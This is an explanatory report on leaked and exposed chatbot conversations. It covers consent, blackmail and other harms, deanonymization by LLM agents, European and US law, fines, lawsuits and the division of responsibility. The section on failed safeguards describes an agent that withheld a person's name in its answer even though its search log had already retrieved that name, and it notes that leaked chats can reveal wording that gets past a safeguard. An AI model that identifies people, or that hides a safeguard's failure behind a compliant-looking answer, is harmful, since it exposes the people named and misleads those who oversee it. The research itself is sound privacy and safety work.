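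These findings are all self-reported, which is a particular problem when people are asked how careful they are. In Malki's survey, 24 percent said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy, but the paper cites an earlier British study in which fewer than 1 percent of people clicked on a privacy policy. The teams led by Kwesi, Malki and Cao also recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research and, as Kwesi's team notes, attracts younger and more technical users. Those people may understand chatbots better than the public does. Commercial interests are involved in Malki's survey as well as the two company surveys, since one of Malki's co-authors works at Google, which makes Gemini.

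### What a click can prove

When a company says that users opted in, its records can show that they ticked a box or pressed a button, but not what they thought would happen next. The woman who assumed that ChatGPT's terms promised the same confidentiality as a therapist had also clicked "agree".

Users who find a privacy setting can still overestimate what it protects. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a participant who opted out of training and turned off the chatbot's memory, then stopped removing personal details from prompts. The participant reasoned that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise not to train on the chats. That may be true, but the promise did not limit who could read the stored chats.

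Tran and colleagues gave each participant 30 short descriptions of a company passing on their ChatGPT conversations, and varied the details. Participants found the sharing more acceptable when the user had consented, and when the chats were anonymized or stripped of personal information. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference. But the descriptions stated only that the user had been asked for consent in advance, so participants could imagine a clear question. The result is therefore little evidence of how people judge consent given by ticking a box to get to the next screen.

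Adding more explanation to the box may not be enough. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) cites research on iPhone privacy labels in which richer labels made people warier of installing apps but did not correct their misunderstandings.

An empty box with a plain label is better evidence of consent than a default, and a company can't reasonably be expected to prove that every user understood every setting. But companies could find out fairly cheaply how many people understand the label. Before launching a share button, they could show the dialog to a few hundred people, as Malki's team did with its deletion screen, and ask whether a friend, the friend's contacts and a stranger using Google would each be able to read the chat. If half of them answered incorrectly about the stranger, the company would know that many of the clicks it recorded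 would come from people who hadn't meant to publish anything.

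## Evidence of harm after exposure

In September 2024 a hacker copied the database of Muah.ai, a site where people create AI companions for sexual chat. Within weeks there were reports that criminals were blackmailing its users. Those reports are the closest thing to a documented case of extortion based on chatbot logs, but they offer little evidence.

Evidence of harm comes in different strengths. A documented harm has happened to real people, and somebody recorded it. A demonstrated harm has happened in a test. A merely plausible one would make sense given what the logs contained, but nobody has shown that it occurred. For exposed chatbot conversations, the grades look like this:

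| Harm | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Plausible, with unconfirmed reports | Reports after the Muah.ai hack; well documented for stolen therapy records |
| Identification by name | Documented if the log includes an email address, demonstrated if it doesn't | One Muah.ai user traced by a researcher; experiments with language models |
| Use of stolen credentials | Demonstrated | Intruders tried fake keys that researchers had planted in prompts |
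| Injury to people mentioned in someone else's chat | Plausible | Their details became public; no known injury |
| Danger to children | Plausible | Strangers could read children's chats; no known approach to a child |
| People ceasing to seek help | Plausible | No known measurement |

### Muah.ai and the reports of blackmail

The hacker who broke into Muah.ai told 404 Media that the service was "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" and that finding vulnerabilities had not taken long (*Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*). There is no evidence that a misconfiguration was involved. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their data has leaked, counts 1.9 million email addresses in the breach, stored alongside users' prompts (*Muah.AI Data Breach*).

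The email addresses made it easy for a blackmailer to reach victims. The companion apps Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat also exposed intimate messages, but Fox News reported that their records contained no full names or email addresses, only IP addresses and device identifiers. A blackmailer would have had to match those against other data before contacting anyone.

Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, showed that identifying a Muah.ai user from a leaked email address could take little work. One user had signed up with a Gmail address made of his first and last name, and Outlook automatically matched it to his job title, employer and professional photo.

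The evidence of extortion is much weaker. Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024) said in an 11 October update that there were reports of active attempts, but that nobody yet knew whether these used people's activity on the site or only the leaked addresses. If they used only the addresses, the criminals may not have read any chats, since anyone with a list of addresses can send the same threat to everybody on it. Deccan Herald attributed the claim to a social media account.

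*The muah.ai data breach*, an article by the law firm Linklaters, describes reports that criminals had contacted IT employees in valuable positions and asked for access to their employers' systems instead of money. This is believable because access to a company can be worth far more than one person's savings. But the article doesn't identify a victim or an employer, and the reports may trace back to the same social media post.

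A similar breach in April 2026 at MyLovely.AI, another companion site, exposed more than 100,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed*, which also reported that posts about the data appeared on a cybercrime forum. Almost 70,000 of the prompts included a user's ID. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* warned users to expect sexual blackmail and attempts to publish their identities. The warning was reasonable, but it is not evidence that either happened.

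### Vastaamo

The best-documented case of extortion with material similar to chat logs involved therapists' notes. Vastaamo, a subcontractor for Finland's public health system, ran psychotherapy clinics across the country. Newsday reported suspicions that it had protected patients' data poorly. An intruder broke into its systems in 2018, but the public learned of it only in 2020, when he demanded about €370,000 in bitcoin from the company. After Vastaamo refused, he began publishing records and asked individual patients for €200 or €500.

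The database covered about 33,000 patients, and more than 24,000 people reported receiving demands, according to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*. Many of the victims were children or people being treated for severe trauma.

Prosecutors said that about 20 patients paid. If they all paid the higher sum, the attacker got at most about €10,000 from patients, or about 40 cents for each reported demand. That figure is useless as a measure of harm because strangers could read the published notes whether or not the patient had paid. VCPost's *Hacker Behind Finland's Largest Cybercrime Targeting Psychotherapy Services Gets 6-Year Prison Sentence* (2024) cites a lawyer, Jenni Raiskio, who blamed the breach for the suicides of at least a few patients. Raiskio's statement can't establish what caused those deaths, but the Court of Appeal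 concluded that the crimes had caused exceptional harm to especially vulnerable people.

Alexander Martin reports that the attacker made the investigation easier by uploading a copy of his own home folder along with the stolen files. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who denies the attack, to nearly seven years in prison. Finland's Supreme Court refused him leave to appeal that July, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026), so the sentence is final. Police are looking for him because the appeal court had released him in September 2025, and his lawyer believes he has left Finland. CyberMaterial reports that Vastaamo's former chief executive, Ville Tapio, had his conviction overturned on appeal.

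Muah.ai is a fairly close parallel to Vastaamo. Most of the open databases described earlier are not, because researchers are the only outsiders known to have read them, whereas Vastaamo's attacker proved he had the records by publishing them. The threats against Vastaamo's patients were also unusually credible, because the patients knew that the notes existed and that a professional had written them about a real person. A chatbot user may have signed up anonymously, and can say that an embarrassing chat was fiction or a question asked for a friend, which will often be true.

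The comparison with Vastaamo understates the risk in one respect, because Codeway's database covered more than 25 million users by the researcher's count, over 700 times as many people as Vastaamo's.

### Why a log without names is not anonymous

A combination of ordinary facts can identify a person in a chat log. Many exposed logs don't include an email address, but that doesn't make them anonymous, and neither does deleting every name before storing the chats.

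Suppose Ana's chats never give her name, but mention that she lives in a certain town, works as a physiotherapist, grew up in Portugal and recently divorced. Say the town has 50,000 adults, of whom one in 500 is a physiotherapist, one in 50 grew up in Portugal and one in 20 is recently divorced. If these facts are unrelated, the number of people expected to fit all of them is:

```
50,000 × 1/500 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.1
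```

Ana is therefore probably the only one. A clinic's staff page may be enough to identify her. Software that deletes names from her chats would not remove any of these facts.

Inferring personal details from someone's writing, a first step toward identifying them, used to take a patient human. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed that language models could do it too. They gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for attributes such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of human labelers. GPT-4 correctly placed one person in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a maneuver drivers use there.

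Staab and colleagues didn't try to name anyone, but by 2026 AI agents that search the web could do that too. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. The agent searched for people who fitted the summary and either gave a name or abstained. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile. The team acknowledges that these users were easy targets, because someone who links to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide.

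#### Tests on conversations with AI

Chats are usually shorter than years of forum posts, so those results may not carry over. Interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 provided a better test. An AI had questioned 1,250 professionals about their work, and Anthropic had removed direct identifiers. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, still linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues named 9 of 33 scientists, though they couldn't fully verify the matches.

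Those rates are high mainly because both teams chose scientists who had talked about their research, and published papers carry their authors' names. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports only 43 verified matches across all 1,250 interviews, or 3.4 percent.

Because the number of missed matches was unknown, Wen and Li built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best systems identified 47 to 48 percent of these people, taking between 41 seconds and about four minutes on average. Some models identified 15 to 28 percent without searching the web, using what they had learned in training.

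They also tested the usual remedy, using software to mask named entities such as places and organizations in 143 interviews that at least one system had already solved. At least one of 12 systems still found the right person in 85.3 percent of them. Replacing the identifying facts with false ones worked much better, cutting the average success rate from 75 to 34 percent, but it makes the text untrue. Some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

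Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, picked 30 real ChatGPT conversations that touched on private matters, masked the names and email addresses, and gave them to an agent with web access. The agent named one person correctly, which the team could confirm because the logs came from a group of at most 12 people. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group.

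An attacker can also match anonymous chats to earlier ones whose author is known. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) compared chats using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of the known users of coding agents, and for up to 10 percent in WildChat, the collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made little difference.

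The 10 percent figure needs careful interpretation because the team set the test to wrongly match no more than 10 percent of users who weren't in the earlier records. If an attacker had equal numbers of known users and strangers, the test would wrongly match about as many strangers as it correctly matched known users. Such a result could help an investigator narrow a search, but it would not justify accusing anyone.

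| Experiment | Text | Candidates | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, web search | 338 Hacker News users | Open web | 67%, with one name in ten wrong |
| Lermen and colleagues, matching | 987 LinkedIn profiles | 1,000 Hacker News accounts | 68%, with one match in ten wrong |
| Lermen and colleagues, matching | The same profiles | 89,000 accounts | 55%, with one match in ten wrong |
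| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews | Open web | 47–48% for the best five systems |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations | Open web | One person |
| Pham and colleagues, coding | About 30 known users | At most 146 users | 50–75% |
| Pham and colleagues, WildChat | About 500 to 1,500 known users | At most 25,357 users | Up to 10% |

The matching results suggest that being one of many candidates protects people less than one might expect. Lermen and colleagues' success rate fell by only 13 percentage points when there were 89 times as many candidates. The amount of text matters more. In another of their tests, which matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, the success rate rose from 3 percent for people whose two sets of posts had one film in common to 48 percent for those with ten or more. This adds to the risk for users of an app like Chat & Ask AI, whose database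 kept each person's complete history together.

#### What identification costs a blackmailer

Trying to name all 25 million Codeway users at $1 to $4 each would cost at least $25 million. Vastaamo's attacker collected less than $1 per demand. On those figures, naming everyone in a leaked database to blackmail them would lose a lot of money, although prices may fall. Blackmailing a few people with a great deal to lose could still be profitable, which would fit the reports about IT staff in the Muah.ai case.

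Once someone knows a person's name, finding out more about them is cheap. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a few public details, typically a full name and an employer or university. It produced a detailed profile within ten minutes for under $3, and more than 90 percent of the facts were accurate.

People who know the user may be able to identify them without any of this. A manager who came across the message about panic attacks, a divorce and a job might recognize the writer at once. None of the experiments measured that risk, and it may be the greater risk for someone with little public presence.

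### Credentials, other people, children and seeking help

The evidence is stronger for stolen credentials than for most other harms, because real intruders took AWS keys that Dragos had planted in prompts and tried to use them. The accounts were empty, so the test provides no evidence of customer losses. Thieves could use passwords and wallet keys from public chats the same way, but there seems to be no published case of a user losing money after one of the exposures described earlier.

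A leaked chat exposes the people it mentions as well as its author. If a reader works out that Ana wrote about her divorce, the reader has also identified her former husband, who didn't write the chat and can't delete it. So far, there is evidence that such people were exposed, such as the patients and schoolchildren whose details were in public Claude chats, but not that they were harmed afterwards.

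A leak can also implicate someone who had nothing to do with the chat. Hunt expected that some of the addresses in the Muah.ai data had been entered by people who didn't own them. Linklaters notes that the site verified email addresses, which should have made this less common. Automated identification can also pick the wrong person. In Wen and Li's tests, an agent sometimes had the right name in its search results but settled on a different answer. In 82 percent of those cases, it named a specific person who was not the author.

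The Bondu toy's transcripts contained enough information for a stranger to pose as someone the child knew, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. The Vastaamo case shows that children can become victims when criminals obtain therapy records. It is unknown whether chats with a toy would be as useful to a criminal.

Exposure might also stop people from asking for help, but the evidence is poor and mixed. Kwesi's team interviewed 21 people about using chatbots for mental health support, and none wanted to stop, despite their worries. However, they hadn't just learned that strangers could read their own chats. Someone who did learn that might go to a doctor instead, or might tell nobody. To find out, researchers would have to follow users after a leak, which is hard if the company hasn't disclosed it.

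### Harmful answers and failed safeguards

Leaked chats can also affect people who never used the chatbot. Readers can get a dangerous answer without having to get past the model's safeguards themselves, as they could with the public Grok chats. A public chat may also show the wording that got past a safeguard, which others can reuse until the company fixes the weakness. This harm is plausible, but no known injury has been traced to an answer found in an exposed log. The added danger depends on whether the answer was correct and whether the information was already easy to find.

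The same logs can show outsiders that a safeguard isn't working. Muah.ai's administrator said that its moderators suspended and deleted all child-related chatbots from its public gallery and from its Discord and Reddit communities. But the stolen database contained many prompts in which users tried to set up role-play of child sexual abuse. Malwarebytes also relayed 404 Media's report that when two people posted about an apparently underage character on the site's Discord server, a moderator told them to take it to private messages. Without the theft, the public would have had little besides the administrator's assurance. The prompts alone don't establish how often the chatbot complied, though.

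An AI agent's search log can contain a person's name even when its answer withholds it. When Wen and Li told their agents not to identify anyone, the average success rate at identifying people fell to 21.6 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where an agent withheld the name, it had already retrieved that name while searching. Someone who read only the answer would think the safeguard had worked. A complete log would show that it had failed, but would also expose the person's identity if it leaked.

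This is a good reason to let outside researchers examine such records under controlled conditions. Wen and Li are not releasing their interviews, but are designing a service that would let others run tests without seeing the identities. A theft like the one at Muah.ai is a bad substitute because it also exposed people who had used the site legally. Hunt described many of them as lonely men whose prompts didn't mention age.

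### Why so few harms are confirmed

Victims often don't know that their chats have been exposed. There is no reliable public account of whether the companies behind the main open databases described earlier told their users. Have I Been Pwned treats the Muah.ai breach as sensitive, so people must sign in to check their own email address. This prevents others, such as a suspicious spouse, from looking them up, but the service helps only people who think to check.

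Those who do know have good reasons to keep quiet. 404 Media tried to contact dozens of people in the Muah.ai data, and none responded. Linklaters thought it highly unlikely that many employees would come forward if doing so meant admitting to a serious crime. People who had done nothing illegal might also prefer not to discuss their chats with the police or a reporter. The most damaging cases may therefore be less likely than others to become public.

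Tracing harm to a particular leak is difficult as well. A blackmail email may use an address from an unrelated breach, and an employer who turns down an applicant needn't explain why. Vastaamo's patients could trace the harm more easily than most victims because the attacker told them what he had and thousands of others received the same demand.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose leaked chats harm 300 people. If one in five learns of the leak, one in five of those can connect it to the harm, and one in 20 of those speaks publicly, the expected number of public cases is 0.6, and the most likely number is zero. These rates are invented, but they show why a lack of public cases is poor evidence that leaks are harmless.

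The lack of reported cases is equally poor evidence of widespread hidden harm, since the record would be just as empty if nobody had been hurt. A blackmail campaign on Vastaamo's scale would also be hard to miss, because thousands of people would receive similar threats and some would go to the police. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone has yet tried to blackmail all the users of a large chat app, though blackmail of a few carefully chosen victims could easily have gone unnoticed. A campaign like that could still happen, since Vastaamo's patients received their demands about two years after the theft, and less than a year has passed since Codeway closed its database.

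## Legal decisions and arguments about who is responsible

European privacy law allows regulators to penalize a company for leaving chats exposed even if nobody can show that a user was harmed, but they have rarely done so. The two known penalties connected with exposed chats both followed the ChatGPT bug of March 2023, and an Italian court has since annulled the larger one.

### Duties under European law

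The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes controllers from processors. A controller decides why and how to use people's data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If Ana types a message about her panic attacks into a wrapper app, the app's developer is normally the controller, and the company hosting the backend that stores the message is a processor. An inference provider that only answers the prompt is usually also a processor. If it trains its own models on the prompt as well, it probably becomes a controller for that use, because it chose the purpose.

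| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Controllers | Build privacy into the service, and by default keep personal data from "an indefinite number of natural persons" unless the individual intervenes |
| 32 | Controllers and processors | Provide security that suits the risk, taking account of cost and available technology |
| 33 | Controllers and processors | A controller tells the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely; a processor tells the controller without undue delay |
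| 34 | Controllers | Tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk |

A company that published every chat by default would clearly violate Article 25, but Grok's users had pressed a share button. That presumably counts as intervening only if they could have known that the button would publish the chat.

Under the GDPR, unauthorized access to personal data is a breach, and this can include access by a researcher. A warning like the one Harry sent to Codeway can start the 72-hour notification period, even if no criminal found the database. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it.

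Article 25 doesn't bind a company merely because it makes software that others use to handle data. A company that provides a hosted backend still has security duties under Article 32, because it stores the data. The maker of a tool that writes an app's code but never handles the app users' data may have no duties under any of the four articles.

### The main American routes

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that promises private chats and leaves them open to strangers may be deceiving its users. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Users can't inspect an app's access rules, so they can hardly avoid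 the risk, but the FTC could struggle to show substantial injury when so few people have reported any. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this ban. Instead, it typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

Every state requires companies to notify people of certain data breaches. These laws were mainly a response to identity theft, and they typically cover a name combined with a listed item, such as a Social Security number. Some also cover medical information, or an email address with its password. A leaked chat about a divorce may therefore require no notice. In many states, the duty also depends on whether someone acquired the data, and a company without access records may not be able to tell. This may help explain why there is so little evidence that companies told users about open databases.

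The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers some health apps that fall outside HIPAA. A company must notify users of a breach within 60 days, and must tell the FTC at the same time if it affects at least 500 people. Sharing health data without the user's permission counts as a breach, so the rule can apply to online trackers. In 2023 the FTC used it against GoodRx, a drug-discount service that had sent users' health information to advertising companies. But the rule protects only health records that can draw information from several sources, so it might cover an app that combines a chatbot with readings from a watch, but probably not a general chatbot in which somebody mentions panic attacks.

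### Italy's fine and its annulment

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), began investigating OpenAI after news reports about the 2023 bug. It ended the investigation with an order, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), that fined OpenAI €15 million. It would be misleading to call this a fine for a leak, because only €320,000, about 2 percent, was for failing to report the breach to the Garante. Another €9 million was for how OpenAI informed people, justified training its models and checked users' ages. The remaining €5.68 million was for not properly carrying out a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered.

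The Garante considered the reporting failure minor. The bug had potentially affected 440 people in Italy, and OpenAI had quickly suspended the service and fixed the fault. OpenAI had also reported the breach, though to a regulator that had no authority over the matter at the time. The €320,000 fine for the failure still comes to more than €700 for each person who may have been affected.

The Garante also treated the data as ordinary. That is fair for names, email addresses and partial card numbers, but less convincing for chat titles, since a title such as "Panic attacks after divorce" could count as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

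OpenAI argued that it was a small research organization with limited resources and had not expected to run a major consumer service. The Garante rejected this defense, holding that a company must comply before it starts handling personal data and that a lack of resources doesn't excuse violations.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole order because the Garante had lost the authority to issue it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across Europe answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main establishment. OpenAI had no European establishment when the bug occurred, so any national regulator could act. OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary four days later, and Ireland's regulator recognized it as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings.

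The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The judge instead followed a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless a final decision already exists. The opinion describes the problem as arising "mainly" with continuing violations, and the judge pointed out that this wording doesn't exclude completed ones. The Garante's approach would also have forced courts to examine a company's conduct before deciding which regulator could investigate it, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains.

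The judgment doesn't establish that OpenAI complied with the law. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that the Irish regulator will now deal with the alleged violations. There seems to be no report of a further appeal. The original decision is now harder to find because, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Garante removed it from its website after the court suspended it.

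The ruling could leave small developers facing more regulators than large ones. ADVANT Nctm notes that any national regulator may be able to act against a company with no recognized establishment in the EU. A small app maker in Istanbul or Hong Kong could therefore face several investigations at once, while a large company with a Dublin office deals mainly with one regulator.

In July 2026 the Garante fined the American operator of the companion service Character.AI €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The fine was for inadequate privacy notices, a late risk assessment and weak protection of minors, not for exposing chats.

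### South Korea's penalty

South Korea's privacy regulator acted on the ChatGPT bug much sooner. In July 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, then about $2,800, for failing to report the leak within 24 hours of learning of it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI*. The bug had affected 687 Korean subscribers, so the fine was about $4 per subscriber.

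The regulator did not penalize OpenAI for the leak itself. It concluded, after technical experts reviewed the bug, that the company had not neglected the protective measures normally expected of it, as Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports. The regulator also recommended that OpenAI inspect its systems and take steps to prevent another leak.

Other users could have seen the names, email addresses and payment details of the 687 people. That count doesn't appear to include people who had only a chat title exposed. So far, no one is known to have been penalized for exposing the text of a conversation.

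There also seems to be no public decision against the companies behind the large app exposures, such as Codeway, Imagime Interactive and 302.ai. This is only weak evidence that regulators aren't interested, because the Garante took about 20 months to fine OpenAI. Codeway's exposure became public less than a year ago, and 302.ai's dates only from October 2026. A European regulator that does impose a fine may have trouble collecting it from a company with no office or assets in the EU.

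### The lawsuits over trackers

American users have begun suing chatbot companies over trackers. The first of three proposed class actions, filed on 31 March 2026, accused Perplexity of giving Meta and Google full access to users' conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). The plaintiff dropped the suit on 1 May, before any defendant had answered the complaint. He can sue again because he withdrew "without prejudice", as PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) explains.

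He originally sued as John Doe. The judge said he could ask to seal particular details, such as tax or financial information, but refused to let him remain anonymous. People who sue over the exposure of private chats may therefore have to use their real names.

A similar suit, *Lim v. OpenAI*, was withdrawn after about a week. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) gives the filing date as 5 May 2026, and p4sc4l's *When a user communicated with ChatGPT* gives the withdrawal date as 13 May.

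In another suit filed that month, *Couture v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT's website sent her questions about her health and finances to Meta and Google. In July, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case and sought a hearing on 5 October, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). There are no reports yet of a court deciding whether any of the three complaints was justified.

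#### What the plaintiffs would have to show

These suits rely largely on wiretap laws. Federal law generally allows interception if one party to the communication consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. A chatbot company could argue that it is a party to the chat and consented to the tracker by installing it. California's law normally requires everyone's consent, so whether the user consented matters much more there.

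OpenAI argues that the plaintiff agreed by accepting a privacy policy under which it shares prompts with vendors and service providers. This argument doesn't fail just because many people never read such policies. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the test is what a reasonable user reading the company's disclosures would understand. A reasonable user might expect a "service provider" to store chats or measure traffic, but it is less obvious that they would expect an advertising company to receive a question about their health.

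The laws also protect the contents of a communication, which federal law defines as its substance or meaning. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner argues that researchers' evidence about ChatGPT and Claude shows web addresses, titles and identifiers going to outside companies, not readable conversations. That distinction may help a chatbot company if its tracker received only a random address, but it is much less useful if the tracker received titles.

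Intent could be another obstacle, because the federal law covers only intentional interception. The Perplexity complaint alleged a deliberate exchange of users' data for advertising benefits, but Bekos and colleagues concluded that trackers on chatbot sites pick up conversations inadvertently. A company that keeps such a tracker after learning what it collects would have a weaker argument that the interception was unintentional.

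Earlier cases about the Meta Pixel tracker give some support to both sides. In June 2026 a federal judge let a California wiretap claim proceed against the online pharmacy Express Scripts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026). The judge found that the plaintiff had sufficiently alleged that Meta collected health information without consent and intercepted messages in transit. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true.

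Two months earlier, another judge had refused to let people who used tax-filing websites sue Meta as a nationwide class (Trevino, 2026, *Court Denies Class Certification in Meta Pixel Case*). Chatbot users might face a similar problem, because they typed different things and may have accepted different versions of a policy.

The size of a class matters because damages can add up across its members. The *Couture* complaint seeks at least $5,000 per violation under California law, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google*. A million users with one violation each could claim $5 billion, while a single user with a $5,000 claim may struggle to find a lawyer.

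### Lovable's dispute over responsibility

A chatbot company chooses which trackers to install, but the owner of an app with an open database may have relied entirely on another company's tools. Lovable has argued that the owner is still responsible. The flaw that Palmer reported is cataloged as CVE-2025-48757, and the entry records that Lovable disputes it because each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application".

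Lovable has a reasonable case because its customers decide what their apps are for and whose data they collect, which is roughly what makes someone a controller under the GDPR. Lovable also can't always tell which data should be private, since some of it, such as a shop's product list, is meant to be public.

The argument is much less convincing when the customer is a beginner who may not know that the app has a database. Such a customer can agree to be responsible for a rule they have never seen, but that doesn't make the rule safer. When Lovable announced a new security scan, it conceded that too many builders "don't have the expertise, or the patience" to deal with security.

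Lovable has also done more than its formal position requires. Palmer reported the flaw on 21 March 2025, and another engineer publicized it on 14 April, according to Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*. Ten days later, Lovable released a scanner that checked whether access rules existed but not whether they worked, so a table with a rule admitting everyone could have passed.

In June 2026, Lovable began automatically scanning apps before publication. Each scan takes 10 to 15 seconds. Fla points out in *Lovable adds automatic security scanning before publishing* that customers still have to choose the automatic repairs. In November 2026, Lovable's head of security described these scans and proposed suspending apps whose owners don't repair faults.

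Suspension would be especially useful for abandoned apps, whose owners may never read a warning. The main risk is false alarms, which could take a working business offline if, for example, a scanner flagged its published contact address as a leak. Lovable could reduce that risk by immediately suspending only apps that expose something plainly private, such as passwords or chatbot conversations, and giving other owners a deadline.

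Customers can't repair faults in Lovable's own service. Borecraft (2026) describes an exposure that became public in April 2026, in which outsiders could read other users' source code and their conversations with Lovable's AI. Lovable first called the visibility of chats in public projects "intentional behavior", but later said it had reversed the change that made the chats readable. Customers might have chosen to make a project public, but they had no access rule of their own to correct.

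### Who can prevent a leak most cheaply?

The American legal scholar and judge Guido Calabresi proposed a general approach to such disputes in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to hold liable whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. That party then has a financial reason to prevent any accident that would cost more than the precautions.

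Suppose 10,000 developers use the same hosted backend. They could each spend two hours checking their access rules. Alternatively, the backend company could spend 1,000 hours building a safe default, after which each developer would need only half an hour to open what the app needs. These figures are illustrative:

```
Every developer checks:  10,000 × 2 hours                 = 20,000 hours
Safe default:            1,000 + 10,000 × 0.5 hours       =  6,000 hours
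```

With 10,000 developers, the safe default saves each of them an hour and a half, for a net saving of 14,000 hours. It saves time overall once the backend has more than about 667 developers, and with 10,000 it would do so unless it took more than 15,000 hours to build. A company whose tool has 50 customers might have a good reason to leave the checks to them, but the operator of a large platform would have difficulty justifying that.

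The calculation assumes that all 10,000 developers do the checks. If 2,000 forget, the first option takes only 16,000 hours but leaves 2,000 apps unchecked. A safe default protects a forgetful developer's app until somebody deliberately opens access to it.

However, a default can't determine who should be able to read a particular record, because only the developer knows whether a table contains public announcements or private chats. The backend company is best placed to prevent tables from having no protection, but the developer is better placed to prevent rules that admit the wrong people. Codeway made the second kind of mistake, although a backend could still warn developers about rules that admit every signed-in user.

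Users are a poor choice as least-cost avoiders. If each of Chat & Ask AI's 25 million users had spent one minute considering whether the app was safe, they would have spent more than 400,000 hours in total without being able to see its access rules.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reaches a similar conclusion without comparing costs. Under its voluntary "secure by design" principles, first published in 2023, software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security and ship products that are safe without extra work by customers. CISA recommends replacing "hardening guides", which explain how to secure a product, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing its security settings.

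The two approaches can lead to different conclusions when the customer is an expert. A hospital with its own security team may be able to configure a specialized system more cheaply than the supplier could, so Calabresi's approach might make the hospital responsible. CISA would still want the supplier to deliver the system secured by default. When the customer is a beginner making a chat app, both approaches support safe default settings.

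Supabase's new default for tables fits CISA's principle, and so does asking coding tools to write an owner-only rule whenever they create a table for chats.

### A division of duties

The same reasoning can apply to the other companies that handle or publish chats. The table includes both existing legal duties and proposals that go beyond them.

| Party | Main duties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| App developer | Limit each chat to its owner, test this with two accounts, keep share pages out of search engines by default, and tell users about exposures | Decides what to collect and who should see it |
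| Hosted backend | Lock new tables and storage buckets, and warn owners of existing ones that are open | One change can protect thousands of apps |
| App-building tool | Write owner-only rules for private data and test that they work before publication | Creates databases for people who may not know they have one |
| Router | Disclose every company that may receive a prompt, and check those companies' retention promises | Chooses a route that developers and users can't see |
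| Inference provider | Keep only what it has said it will keep, secure it, and report break-ins quickly | Has to read prompts to answer them |
| App store | Test popular chat apps for open databases and remove apps left unrepaired | Can make testing a condition of sale and can reach every developer it lists |
| Search engine | Offer a simple way to keep both a page and its address out of results, and remove exposed chats quickly | Designs the controls that site owners use |
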